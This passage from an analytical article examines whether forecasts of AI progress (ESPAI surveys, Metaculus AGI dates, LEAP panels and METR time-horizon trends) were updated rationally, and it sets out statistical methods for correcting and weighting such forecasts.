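| Both succeed | 25% | 25%, 50%, 100% | 0.3125 |

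The average movement is 0.1875. This equals the uncertainty at the start, 0.25 × 0.75, because none remains at the end. Someone who overreacts to every piece of news will move more than this on average, and someone who underreacts will move less.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to over 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their probabilities moved about 20% more than they should have. People who moved a lot on one question also tended to move a lot on others, so the excess movement seems to be a lasting habit. Prices in a large sports betting market passed the test. Individuals can therefore overreact while the average of a group underreacts, so testing one doesn't show whether the other is rational.

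The test doesn't work on a series of expected dates for human-level AI alone. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any such series, even one that keeps jumping between 2030 and 2050, could come from a rational forecaster who always sees a small chance of an enormous change, such as AI taking another ten thousand years. To judge whether a date has moved too much, we need to know how uncertain the forecaster was. Probabilities don't have this problem because they can't go below 0 or above 1. A forecaster who wants others to be able to check their updating should therefore publish the chance of human-level AI by a fixed year as well as a median date.

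### Why rational forecasts drift

A forecast can satisfy the martingale rule and still move in the same direction nearly every time. Suppose a forecaster sees an 80% chance that today's methods will lead to human-level AI in 2035. There is a 90% chance that next year's research will go well, which would raise the forecast to 85%. There is a 10% chance of a serious setback, which would cut it to 35%. The average is

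0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 35% = 80%,

so the forecast is rational, although it will probably rise. If the forecaster moved to 85% today to get ahead of the news, they would be overconfident.

Dates behave the same way. Suppose human-level AI will arrive in 2085 if today's methods fail, and the forecaster's average arrival date is now 2045. A good year, which happens nine times out of ten, moves the average to 2042.5, and a setback moves it to 2067.5. Because the date usually moves earlier, a critic could easily conclude that the forecaster keeps underestimating AI.

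As time passes without a milestone arriving, its forecast date usually moves later. A milestone with a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year has a median arrival date 20 years away, which in 2026 is 2046. If it hasn't arrived by 2027, the yearly chance is still 3.4%, so the median is still 20 years away and the date becomes 2047. The date moves a year later for every year without the milestone, even though the forecast is correct each time.

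The average date does follow the martingale rule. In this example it is about 29 years away, because a few very late arrivals pull it up. Each year there is a 96.6% chance that it moves one year later, and a 3.4% chance that the milestone arrives and the date falls by about 28.4 years. The expected change is

0.966 × 1 − 0.034 × 28.4 ≈ 0.

When the milestone arrives, the median date moves earlier by only about 19.5 years, so its expected change is 0.966 − 0.034 × 19.5 ≈ +0.3 years. A rational forecaster's median for this milestone therefore moves later by about 0.3 years per year on average, or by a full year if we count only the cases where the milestone hasn't arrived yet.

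Forecasters who are unsure of the yearly chance should move their dates back even faster. Suppose someone thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be 3.4% or 0.5%. After 20 years without the milestone, the probability that it is 3.4% falls from 50% to 36%, so the expected wait gets longer. A constant wait is rational for someone who is sure of the yearly chance, but nobody had good reason to be sure, so six decades of predictions that human-level AI was about 20 years away still look bad.

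Forecasts on questions with a deadline drift downwards for the same reason. A reader of *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* suggested asking whether a ten-sided die, rolled once a day, will show a zero within ten days. The correct forecast starts at about 65%. If no zero comes up, it falls every day, to 41% after five days and 10% after nine. Most forecasts on whether AI will do something by a certain date should fall like this until it happens or the deadline passes.

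In hindsight, forecasts can also seem to have drifted in a direction that nobody could have predicted at the time. Suppose a milestone is equally likely to arrive in 2030 or 2050, and forecasters get one clue a year that points to the right date three times out of four. Their expected date starts at 2040, and they can't know then which way it will move. But if the true date is 2030, their expected date will average 2037.5 after one clue and 2036 after two. Once we know that the milestone came in 2030, the earlier forecasts will seem to have moved slowly towards an obvious answer.

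A steady drift is still some evidence of slow updating, because slow forecasters produce it more often than rational ones. If the two explanations seemed equally likely at first, and slow forecasters were twice as likely to produce the drift, seeing it would raise the probability of slow updating from 50% to 67%. Outcomes provide better evidence. If forecasts have just risen to 60% on many questions and 70% of the events happen, the forecasts rose too little.

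### Is Metaculus slow?

The blogger Scott Alexander found it suspicious that a Metaculus forecast had fallen almost every day. If a share price did that for twenty days, he argued, investors would notice around the tenth day and bet against the share. He suspected that the way Metaculus combines forecasts caused the steady fall. After surprising news, people who have already made a forecast may not come back to update it, so the combined forecast moves only as new people arrive.

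For example, suppose 40 people have forecast 80% when news comes out that cuts the true chance to 10%. None of them updates, and four new people a day forecast 10%. After five days, the average of all the forecasts is still 57%. The median is still 80%, because the 40 old forecasts outnumber the 20 new ones. By the eleventh day there are 44 new forecasts, and the median has dropped to 10%. A median can therefore stay unchanged for longer than an average does and then move suddenly. In practice people's forecasts differ, so it would move more smoothly. Alexander thought that Metaculus's formula was somewhat better than a simple average, but not good enough to avoid the problem.

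*Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* checked whether a rise in the community forecast on one day predicted another rise the next, using about 1,000 yes/no questions. On most questions it predicted a small fall, probably because a few forecasters can move the forecast at random before it returns to where it was. On the questions with the most forecasts, the correlation was positive but only about 0.1, so a 10-point rise predicted a further rise of about 1 point. This effect disappeared over two days. The analyst had to work hard to find any momentum and wasn't fully convinced it was real.

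This is good evidence that Metaculus doesn't take weeks to absorb ordinary news, but weaker evidence about AI timelines. A person who forecast human-level AI in 2022 may not revisit the question for a year, because nothing forces them to and the answer won't be known for a long time. A lag of months would barely show up in a test of one-day changes.

### How far the dates have moved

Forecasts of when human-level AI, or something close to it, will arrive have moved both earlier and later. The ESPAI dates below come from Grace and colleagues. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues recontacted people who had answered the 2016 ESPAI survey. The Metaculus dates come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* and from *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, an essay by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours. The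 last row comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Forecast | Old and new dates | Change in date | Change in waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, HLMI, 2016 to 2022 | 2061, 2060 | 1 year earlier | 7 years shorter |
| ESPAI, HLMI, 2022 to 2023 | 2060, 2047 | 13 years earlier | 14 years shorter |
| 49 ESPAI respondents, HLMI, 2016 to 2019 | 2062, 2076 | 14 years later | 11 years longer |
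| Metaculus, "weak" AGI, early 2020 to July 2023 | About 2051, January 2026 | 25 years earlier | About 28 years shorter |
| Metaculus, general AI, during 2025 | July 2031, November 2033 | 28 months later | About 16 months longer |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, automated coder, early 2026 | Late 2029, mid-2028 | Over a year earlier | Over a year shorter |

The last column, the expected wait, is more useful. If a forecaster believes the yearly chance of reaching the milestone is constant, their expected wait stays the same when there is no news, so a change in it shows that something other than the passage of time changed their mind. For example, the 2016 and 2022 ESPAI surveys gave almost the same date, but the expected wait fell from 45 years to 38.

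### The ESPAI surveys

ESPAI's 13-year jump could in principle come from a change in who answered. The 2022 survey went to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. The 2023 survey added three conferences and a journal, and had about four times as many respondents. But where Grace and colleagues checked, the 2023 respondents from NeurIPS and ICML had very similar opinions to everyone else.

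Differences between groups of researchers also seem too small to explain the jump. The largest known gap, between people who studied in Asia and everyone else, is 11 years, so even a complete switch from one group to the other would account for only 11 of the 13 years. The wording of the questions doesn't explain the jump either. Even the half of the 2023 sample whose version of the question tends to produce later dates put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years for the whole 2022 sample. AI researchers therefore probably did change their minds.

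The 13-year jump is less dramatic as a change in probability. The 2022 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060. A straight line between those points gives about 33% by 2047, the year to which the 2023 respondents gave 50%, so the chance of HLMI by 2047 rose by about 17 points. In Augenblick and Rabin's terms, the movement was the square of that change, about 0.03, and the initial uncertainty was 0.33 × 0.67 ≈ 0.22. A rational forecaster's total movement by the time the question is settled equals the initial uncertainty on average, which is enough for about seven revisions of this size. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the two surveys, so one such revision is unsurprising.

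Forecasts of nearer milestones moved less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average date moved one year earlier. The date by which HLMI had a 10% chance moved only two years earlier, from 2029 to 2027. Most of the change therefore concerned whether HLMI would take a few decades or much longer.

The surveys can't show whether researchers updated too slowly. The first three rounds contain only two revisions, of 1 year and then 13 years in the same direction, which give Nordhaus's regression a single data point. Perhaps researchers should have reacted earlier to the progress in language models before 2022, or perhaps they learned something from ChatGPT that they couldn't have known before. Coibion and Gorodnichenko's test needs the actual date of HLMI, so nobody can run it on these forecasts yet.

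### The same people, three years later

Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem of changing samples by asking the same people twice. They wrote to all 352 respondents from the 2016 survey and could match 49 complete answers from 2019 with the originals. Their date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. If the yearly chance of HLMI were constant, the passing of time would explain only about three of those 14 years. But the change was not statistically significant, and with so few people it could easily be noise. Zhang and colleagues also surveyed a new sample of researchers, who gave 2060, almost the same as the 2016 figure of 2058, calculated in the same way.

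Meanwhile, the 2019 sample gave earlier dates than the 2016 sample for 13 of 18 individual milestones, many of them much earlier. The date for AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, and the date for it to do well in the Putnam mathematics competition moved 29 years earlier. These shifts are more impressive because the 2016 survey asked when each milestone would be feasible, while the 2019 survey asked when someone would achieve it in public, which can't happen any sooner.

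Oddly, the forecast dates for the milestones moved much closer while the date for HLMI didn't. The two can be consistent, because HLMI requires machines to do every task, and the hardest tasks may not have become any easier. But in the new sample there was no significant correlation between a person's milestone dates and their HLMI date. Researchers seem to have treated the two as almost separate questions, which is hard to justify if progress on the milestones is any guide to overall progress.

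One of these milestones gives a rare chance to compare a revision with an outcome. In 2016 researchers gave AI a 50% chance of beating human players across a set of Atari games by late 2033. In 2019 they moved that date more than nine years earlier, to 2024. DeepMind's Agent57 reached the milestone in March 2020, five or six months after most of them had answered. The revision was in the right direction, but the new date was still about four years too late.

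Coibion and Gorodnichenko test for this pattern, but the surprisingly-early bias can also produce it, because the first milestones to arrive tend to have positive errors. A fair test would use forecasts of a score on a fixed date, where the error can go either way. Among the forecasts in earlier sections, superforecasters in the XPT raised their forecasts for the MATH benchmark and were still too low, but people who answered the AI Digest survey after o3's FrontierMath result overshot.

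### Metaculus since 2020

Metaculus's forecasts of AGI changed far more than ESPAI's. In July 2023, Metaculus forecasters expected "weak" AGI, the less demanding version, in January 2026, about 25 years earlier than they had expected in early 2020. Their forecast date for the more demanding version moved 28 months later during 2025, then moved earlier again. In late February 2026 it was April 2033, according to Metaculus's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, on which about 1,800 people had made forecasts by then.

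We should expect part of the 2025 move to later dates just from the passing of time. If the yearly chance of the event is constant, the median should have moved 12 months later over the year, so only about 16 of the 28 months need another explanation. The passing of time can't explain the 25-year move to earlier dates. Rational forecasters could have moved their dates that far if they had seen strong evidence, and the period did include GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4.

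Of the series here, only Metaculus's is long enough for Nordhaus's test. Six years of forecasts, measured every three months, contain about 22 pairs of successive revisions, which gives λ a standard error of about 1/√22 ≈ 0.21. The test could therefore detect a λ above roughly 0.4. It could just detect a lag as large as the one Coibion and Gorodnichenko found in inflation forecasts, but not one of 0.2. Researchers should run the test on the probability of AGI by a fixed year, which Metaculus's full distributions provide, rather than on the median date. They would also need to check whether people who return to the question revise their forecasts more than the community forecast changes, because the crowd may be slower to update than its members.

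### Forecasters who changed direction twice

Following individual forecasters avoids changes in the sample, but their records are short. The best-documented are those of Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the people behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing it. Both men moved their dates later during 2025. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, January 2026), a response to news reports about the change, describes a gradual shift rather than a dramatic reversal.

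Three months later, their timelines had shortened again. Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved earlier by a similar amount. They define an automated coder as an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the summer, AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines still, and somewhat more confidence in them.

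Many other forecasters revised their timelines in the same way. According to 80,000 Hours, expected dates for AGI moved sharply earlier after OpenAI released its first reasoning models in late 2024. In the second half of 2025, they moved even later than they had been before those models existed. The follow-up, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, describes how timelines then shortened again.

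If forecasters repeatedly move one way and then reverse, λ is negative, which is a sign of overreaction. But two reversals are far too few to show it. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of a total movement (the sum of squared changes) above 2.69. If someone's chance of AGI by 2030 swung by 20 percentage points each time, every swing would add 0.2² = 0.04, and it would take 68 swings to pass that limit. Augenblick and Rabin believe the true limit is closer to 1.31, which would still take 33 swings to pass. Pooling many forecasters helps less than it seems, because they were all reacting to the same models.

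When asked whether another year of data should make them more certain about when the automated coder will arrive, Kokotajlo and Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, replied that it should on average, but that their uncertainty could grow if timelines turned out longer. A later date spreads the probability over more years, and computing power and the research workforce will probably grow more slowly further into the future. The martingale rule allows this because uncertainty has to fall only on average and can rise after a particular piece of news.

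### LEAP's nine-month change

LEAP has the same advantage as Zhang and colleagues' panel and includes more people. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, it asked panelists how much AI will matter by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which Nate Silver devised to rank technologies. Credit cards are level 7, a "technology of the decade". Electricity is level 8, agriculture level 9 and the rise of humans level 10. Panelists assigned a probability to each level, and the Forecasting Research Institute calculated each person's expected level.

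| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The figures for experts and superforecasters cover the 264 people in those groups who answered both times. The share of experts who thought level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice changed from level 7 to level 8. Because 2040 was nine months closer, panelists who had learned nothing new should have lowered their forecasts slightly, so the rise reflects a real change of opinion.

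Even so, an average rise isn't evidence that the earlier forecasts were irrational. Under the martingale rule, a forecaster can't know the direction of the next revision in advance. But everyone on the panel saw the same nine months of news, so the 264 people provide roughly one observation for testing that rule. If the news was better than expected, nearly all of them should have raised their forecasts.

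The differences between panelists are more informative. About 74% of them stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one level. Public news can hardly justify large moves in both directions. Some panelists may have learned different things, but others probably gave a rough answer each time. Random error of this kind makes people seem to change their minds too much. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that an error with variance σ² in each answer adds 2σ² to the expected gap between movement and the fall in uncertainty.

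Because panelists gave full probabilities, researchers could apply Augenblick and Rabin's test to each person's answers by adding up the movement across all the levels. But the test would be weak. Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3, and if each of the 264 panelists had moved four levels by 5 percentage points, the total would be 264 × 4 × 0.05² = 2.64. The panelists also saw the same news, which would make the test weaker still.

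Nordhaus's test needs two revisions per person, so researchers can't run it until LEAP asks the question a third time. Until then, they can use the first answer in place of the previous revision, since a rational forecaster's first answer shouldn't predict how they will revise it relative to everyone else. If the highest forecasts mostly came down and the lowest mostly went up, much of the original disagreement was noise.

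## Did forecasters ignore information they had?

At least once, many forecasters probably ignored information they had. In spring 2026, LEAP asked its panel how fast METR's time horizon would grow, and the median forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public were all lower than METR's published trends implied. But after progress speeds up, even a forecaster who uses every trend sensibly can underestimate it for several years in a row.

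### The trends and the forecasts

An orthogonality test of time-horizon forecasts can use the published doubling time as the known information. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, reports that the horizon at 50% success had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that the 80% horizon followed a similar trend but was about a fifth as long. The horizon of recent models was doubling faster, about every four months, and by July 2025 METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) described this as "likely not an outlier". A month later, ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) estimated a doubling time of 135 days for 2025, against about 210 days historically. With data up to April 2026, METR's fitted doubling time was about 188 days over all years and 129 days since 2023, according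 to *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*.

LEAP's survey opened on April 20, 2026, when the record 80% horizon was 1.5 hours and 255 days of the year were left. If the horizon doubles every *D* days, it should end the year at

1.5 × 2^(255/*D*) hours.

A trend can also be estimated from the 80% record itself. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reports that GPT-5 set the record in August 2025, at 25 minutes.

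| Forecast or trend | Doubling time | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public (median) | 8.4 months | 3.0 hours |
| Experts (median) | 7.1 months | 3.4 hours |
| Superforecasters (median) | 6.9 months | 3.5 hours |
| METR's trend over all years | 6.2 months | 3.8 hours |
| The 80% record since August 2025 | 4.6 months | 5.4 hours |
| METR's trend since 2023 | 4.2 months | 5.9 hours |
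| A doubling every four months | 4.0 months | 6.4 hours |

The experts' median is almost exactly what the original seven-month doubling time would give. Todd's forecast of 6 hours was close to the trend since 2023.

The panel's dates for an 80% horizon of 8 hours are much further from the trends. Starting from 1.5 hours, METR's slower trend reaches 8 hours in July 2027 and its faster one in February 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. The experts' two medians together imply that the horizon would double every seven months until the end of 2026 and then about every three years.

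### What happened next

On May 8, METR's result for the Mythos preview raised the record to 3 hours and 6 minutes. The slower trend would have reached that in early November and the faster one in early September. But records move in jumps, so one model four months ahead of the faster trend doesn't show that the trend is too slow. The baseline of 1.5 hours was arguably already out of date when the survey opened, like the revenue figure in the AI Digest survey. Todd dates the 3-hour result to April, but panelists couldn't have known it then because METR hadn't published it.

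The question stays open until December 31, and the median expert's forecast could still be several hours too low. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities, but judged it roughly on trend. In late October, Todd thought 6 hours by the end of the year was on track.

The outcome also depends on how METR does the measuring. METR models the chance that an AI completes a task that takes a human *t* hours as

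1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is then *h* / 4^(1/β). If *h* is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is 1.2 hours. If β is 0.8, it is 2.1 hours, although the 50% horizon hasn't changed.

This makes the 80% horizon very sensitive to a few failures on easy tasks. METR (2026) reports in a technical note that if Claude Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its 80% horizon would have almost doubled, but its 50% horizon would have dropped from 12 hours to 9 despite the better results. Fitting other reasonable curves raises recent 80% horizons by up to 100%. In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake that had been lowering 80% horizons, so part of the rise since GPT-5 may come from the change in method.

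The doubling time is much more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long humans need for each task. Errors in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A forecaster could therefore have reasonably distrusted the 1.5-hour horizon while trusting the trend.

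### Equal steps that look unequal

The forecasts may have been low because people think in hours instead of doublings. Between August 2025 and April 2026, the 80% record rose from 25 minutes to 90. Over the rest of 2026, a period of almost the same length, adding another 65 minutes would give about 2.6 hours, while multiplying by 3.6 again would give 5.4 hours. The panel's medians of 3 to 3.5 hours are closer to the first figure.

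Percentage scores have a similar problem at both ends of the scale. Suppose a benchmark score starts at 10% and its log odds rise by 1 every six months.

| Months | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 10% | 23% | 45% | 69% | 86% | 94% |
| Gain in points | – | 13 | 22 | 24 | 17 | 8 |

Progress in this example is perfectly steady, but the gains in percentage points grow and then shrink. A forecaster who sees the score rise from 10% to 23% and adds another 13 points predicts 36%, which is 9 points too low. A year later, the same method adds 24 points to 69% and predicts 93%, which is 7 points too high. The starting score therefore predicts the error, and forecasters know that score when they make the forecast, so these forecasts fail an orthogonality test.

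This may help explain why respondents to the AI Digest survey forecast too low a score on Cybench, which started at 35%, and too high a score on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI read explanations from a few dozen respondents. On Cybench, some stressed how hard the tasks were instead of extending the trend. On SWE-bench Verified, some started from o3's score of 72% and argued that scores rise quickly on the steep part of the curve. But a score that rises steadily in log odds gains percentage points fastest at 50%, so the steepest part was already over at 72%.

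### Have trend lines beaten people?

There seems to be no large study that scores human forecasts of AI against a fixed extrapolation rule. The closest is the XPT, where the median forecast did not beat trend extrapolation, but most of its questions weren't about AI. Results from individual cases are mixed.

Ajeya Cotra openly weighed two trends in forecasting AI progress. In January 2026, the best model had a 50% horizon of about 5 hours. According to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because the recent trend might have been faster, Cotra raised the median to 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40. The faster trend, a doubling every four months, would have given about 37 hours, so on a log scale Cotra had moved only about a third of the way towards it from the long-run trend.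 Opus 4.6 came out in February with a horizon of about 12 hours, and by March 5 Cotra was guessing over 100 hours for December.

It may never be possible to score that guess. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had in May. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that the update adds much longer tasks.

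Extrapolation can also fail badly. Between late 2024 and April 2025, the FrontierMath record rose from 2% to 19%, a gain of about 2.4 in log odds in five months. Extending that pace to December would have given about 92%. The median LEAP expert forecast 31%, much closer to the actual 40%. The superexponential line in *AI 2027*, which assumes accelerating growth, also overshot. A reader of tdo's post noticed that it put the 80% horizon at 4 hours at the end of 2025. The record was still 1.5 hours the following April.

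Whether a trend line beats the forecasters therefore depends on which line is used, and the data often don't show which is right. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four differently shaped curves to METR's results, and all four fit equally well. A steady exponential reaches a 50% horizon of one month in September 2028, on average. A curve that bends upwards gets there ten months earlier, and one that levels off almost never does. Sarma and colleagues also point out that extrapolation can't predict breakthroughs or plateaus. A fair comparison would need an extrapolation rule chosen in advance.

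A trend in METR's measure is also weak evidence about other kinds of work. METR's November update included a task in which AI models designed new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from other benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google report for work inside their companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times longer. A forecaster who expected slow progress on messy real-world projects may have been right about those projects and still have forecast too low on LEAP's question.

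### Learning that a trend has changed

The best defence of the forecasters who were too low is that they couldn't know which trend would continue. Suppose a forecaster in 2025 gives equal odds to a doubling every seven months and a doubling every four. Over a year, a one-hour horizon would grow to 2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3 hours on the first trend and 2³ = 8 hours on the second, so the forecaster expects

0.5 × 3.3 + 0.5 × 8 ≈ 5.6 hours.

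If the faster trend holds, the answer is 8, and this rational forecast is 2.4 hours too low.

The errors continue after the first year because one fast year could be luck. Suppose the forecaster thinks annual growth varies around its trend with a standard deviation of one doubling. Each year of eightfold growth then multiplies the odds of the faster trend over the slower one by about 2.3. The table shows what happens if growth is eightfold every year.

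| Year | Chance given to the faster trend | Expected growth | Actual growth | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5.6-fold | 8-fold | +2.4 |
| 2 | 70% | 6.6-fold | 8-fold | +1.4 |
| 3 | 84% | 7.2-fold | 8-fold | +0.8 |
| 4 | 92% | 7.6-fold | 8-fold | +0.4 |

All four errors have the same sign, and every revision is upwards, so Coibion and Gorodnichenko's test would wrongly flag this forecaster too. But if the slower trend had held, the errors would have been −2.4, −1.4, −0.8 and −0.4. The forecaster was unbiased at the start and looks biased only because we know which trend held.

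Todd's account of the errors is consistent with this explanation. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, and Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the faster one. Todd moved to the faster trend by the end of 2025 and says the forecasts were more accurate after that.

The defence is weaker for the LEAP panel, because by April 2026 the seven-month doubling time no longer matched recent progress. The reanalysis that fitted the four curves estimated the recent doubling time at 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1). A forecaster who gave equal weight to doubling times of seven and four months would have had a median of about 4.7 hours for the end of 2026, not 3.4.

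A forecaster could still defend 3.4 hours by expecting a slowdown. Laboratories had been multiplying the computing power they used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success, and they can't do that indefinitely. A forecaster who gives equal probability to a stall, the old trend and the new trend gets a median of about 3.4 hours, the value on the old trend.

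*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives another reason to expect slower growth, though it came out too late for the panel to use. In METR's data, tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but difficulty rises steadily after that. So going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The record 80% time horizon was under 30 minutes in 2025 and over 30 minutes by April 2026, so slower growth was a reasonable guess.

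Neither argument justifies a forecast of 2030 for an 8-hour horizon. If a forecaster gave each possibility a one-third probability, the median date would be September 2027. To forecast 2030, they would have to think that a long slowdown was more likely than not, or that METR would run out of tasks long enough to measure an 8-hour horizon. The second worry had some basis, since METR's suite had only 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours, according to Cotra.

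### Telling learning from neglect

If forecasters are learning, their errors should shrink. A forecaster who never abandons the seven-month trend predicts 3.3-fold growth every year when actual growth is 8-fold, so the forecast is always too low by 4.7, while the learner's error falls from 2.4 to 0.4 in four years. LEAP could check whether errors shrink by asking about the time horizon every year, always for the same number of months ahead. One trend change isn't enough evidence, because forecasters may have started with the wrong odds. Researchers would need many data series, including some in which progress slowed, where learners' forecasts should be too high for a while.

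For each question, researchers could measure how far the published trend was above the forecast and run

error = *c* + *d* × (trend − forecast),

with everything in doublings. If forecasters already gave the trend the right weight, *d* is zero. If *d* is 1 and *c* is 0, they would have done better, on average, to copy the trend. For the median LEAP expert, METR's trend since 2023 was 0.8 doublings above the forecast. If the year ends at 6 hours, the error will also be 0.8, but a single question can't distinguish a useful trend from a lucky one.

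A quicker test would be to ask panelists separately how fast the horizon has been doubling and how fast it will double next year. Someone who answers seven months to both hasn't looked at the recent data, while someone who answers four and then seven knows the data and expects a slowdown, a forecast that can be scored in later surveys. LEAP could also show METR's published doubling times to a random half of the panel. If that half gave clearly higher forecasts, many panelists must have been neglecting public information, because anyone who had already taken the doubling times into account would have no reason to change their forecast.

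## How should surveys, tournaments and markets be corrected and weighted?

If a source's past errors followed a pattern, readers can use that pattern to correct its next forecast. They can then combine several corrected forecasts, giving more weight to the more accurate sources. Both steps rely on past errors, and AI forecasts have a record of only a few years, so a careless correction can easily make a forecast worse.

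### Correcting a single source

A Mincer-Zarnowitz regression doubles as a correction. For the invented forecaster in the section on statistical tests, the line was

outcome = 19.7 + 0.73 × forecast,

so when this forecaster next predicts 30, a reader should expect about 42. If the forecaster predicts 90, the line gives 85. But none of the original forecasts was above 70, so there is no evidence that this forecaster guesses too high on easy benchmarks, and the reader should leave the 90 alone.

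The calibration regression corrects probabilities in the same way. But none of the large studies of market accuracy reports a slope for AI contracts, so anyone correcting the prices of those contracts has to use a slope estimated on another subject.

An estimated bias is partly luck, and the usual remedy is shrinkage, which means applying only part of the estimated correction. In the AI Digest survey, forecasts for the four benchmarks scored in percentages were too low by 6.6 points on average, with a standard error of 6. Suppose a reader had assumed beforehand that biases of this kind centre on zero with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best correction is then

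6.6 × 5² / (5² + 6²) ≈ 2.7 points.

If 16 independent benchmarks had given the same average error, the standard error would have been about 3 and the correction 4.9 points.

The next table shows how much squared error each approach adds on average, depending on the true bias.

| True bias | No correction | Add the full 6.6-point estimate | Add the shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | 36 | 6 |
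| 5 points | 25 | 36 | 15 |
| 10 points | 100 | 36 | 41 |

The last two columns average over all the estimates that chance could have produced, not just 6.6. Correcting by the full estimate is better than not correcting only if the true bias is larger than 6 points, and the reader can't know whether it is.

The answer depends heavily on the starting assumption. Someone who had seen forecasters underestimate earlier benchmarks might centre it on +5 instead of zero, and would then add 5.7 points. That's reasonable as long as those earlier errors weren't also used to calculate the 6.6.

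Adding percentage points also fails near the ends of the scale, since a forecast of 99% can't become 101.7%. Readers should estimate and apply the correction in log odds, or in doublings for time horizons and revenue. They should also check whether the forecasters have already changed their methods. Todd had switched to the faster trend by the end of 2025, so a correction based on earlier forecasts would make later forecasts too fast.

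### Combining two sources

In 1969 the economists J. M. Bates and Clive Granger worked out the best weights for averaging two unbiased forecasts. If the errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and a correlation of ρ, the weight on forecast 1 should be

*w*₁ = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂),

and forecast 2 gets the rest.

Suppose the errors of an expert survey and a public poll have standard deviations of 10 and 20 points. If the errors are uncorrelated, the experts get a weight of 400/500 = 0.8 and the public gets 0.2. Averaging the two this way reduces the standard deviation from the experts' 10 points to 8.9, so even a much worse source helps a little.

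If the correlation is 0.5, the experts get a weight of 300/300 = 1 and the public gets zero. With these numbers, the public's error is exactly the experts' error plus unrelated noise, so the public's forecast adds no information. At a correlation of 0.8, the public's weight is −0.33. If the experts forecast 50 and the public 62, the combined forecast is 46, which is below both because the error that pushed the public's forecast too high probably pushed the experts' too high as well. Few people would trust that result unless they were very sure of the correlation.

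In practice a plain average often beats one weighted this way, because nobody knows the true standard deviations. The next table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error of the combined forecast, assuming that errors are uncorrelated and that the experts' errors have a standard deviation of 10.

| Public poll's standard deviation | Best possible weights | Equal weights | Weights estimated from four past errors each |
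|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.7 |
| 14 | 8.2 | 8.7 | 9.0 |
| 20 | 8.9 | 11.2 | 9.9 |

AI forecasts cover roughly four separate periods, so there are only about four past errors from which to estimate weights. With so few, equal weights do better than estimated ones unless one source is much worse than the other. Estimating the correlation between the sources' errors as well would add more noise.

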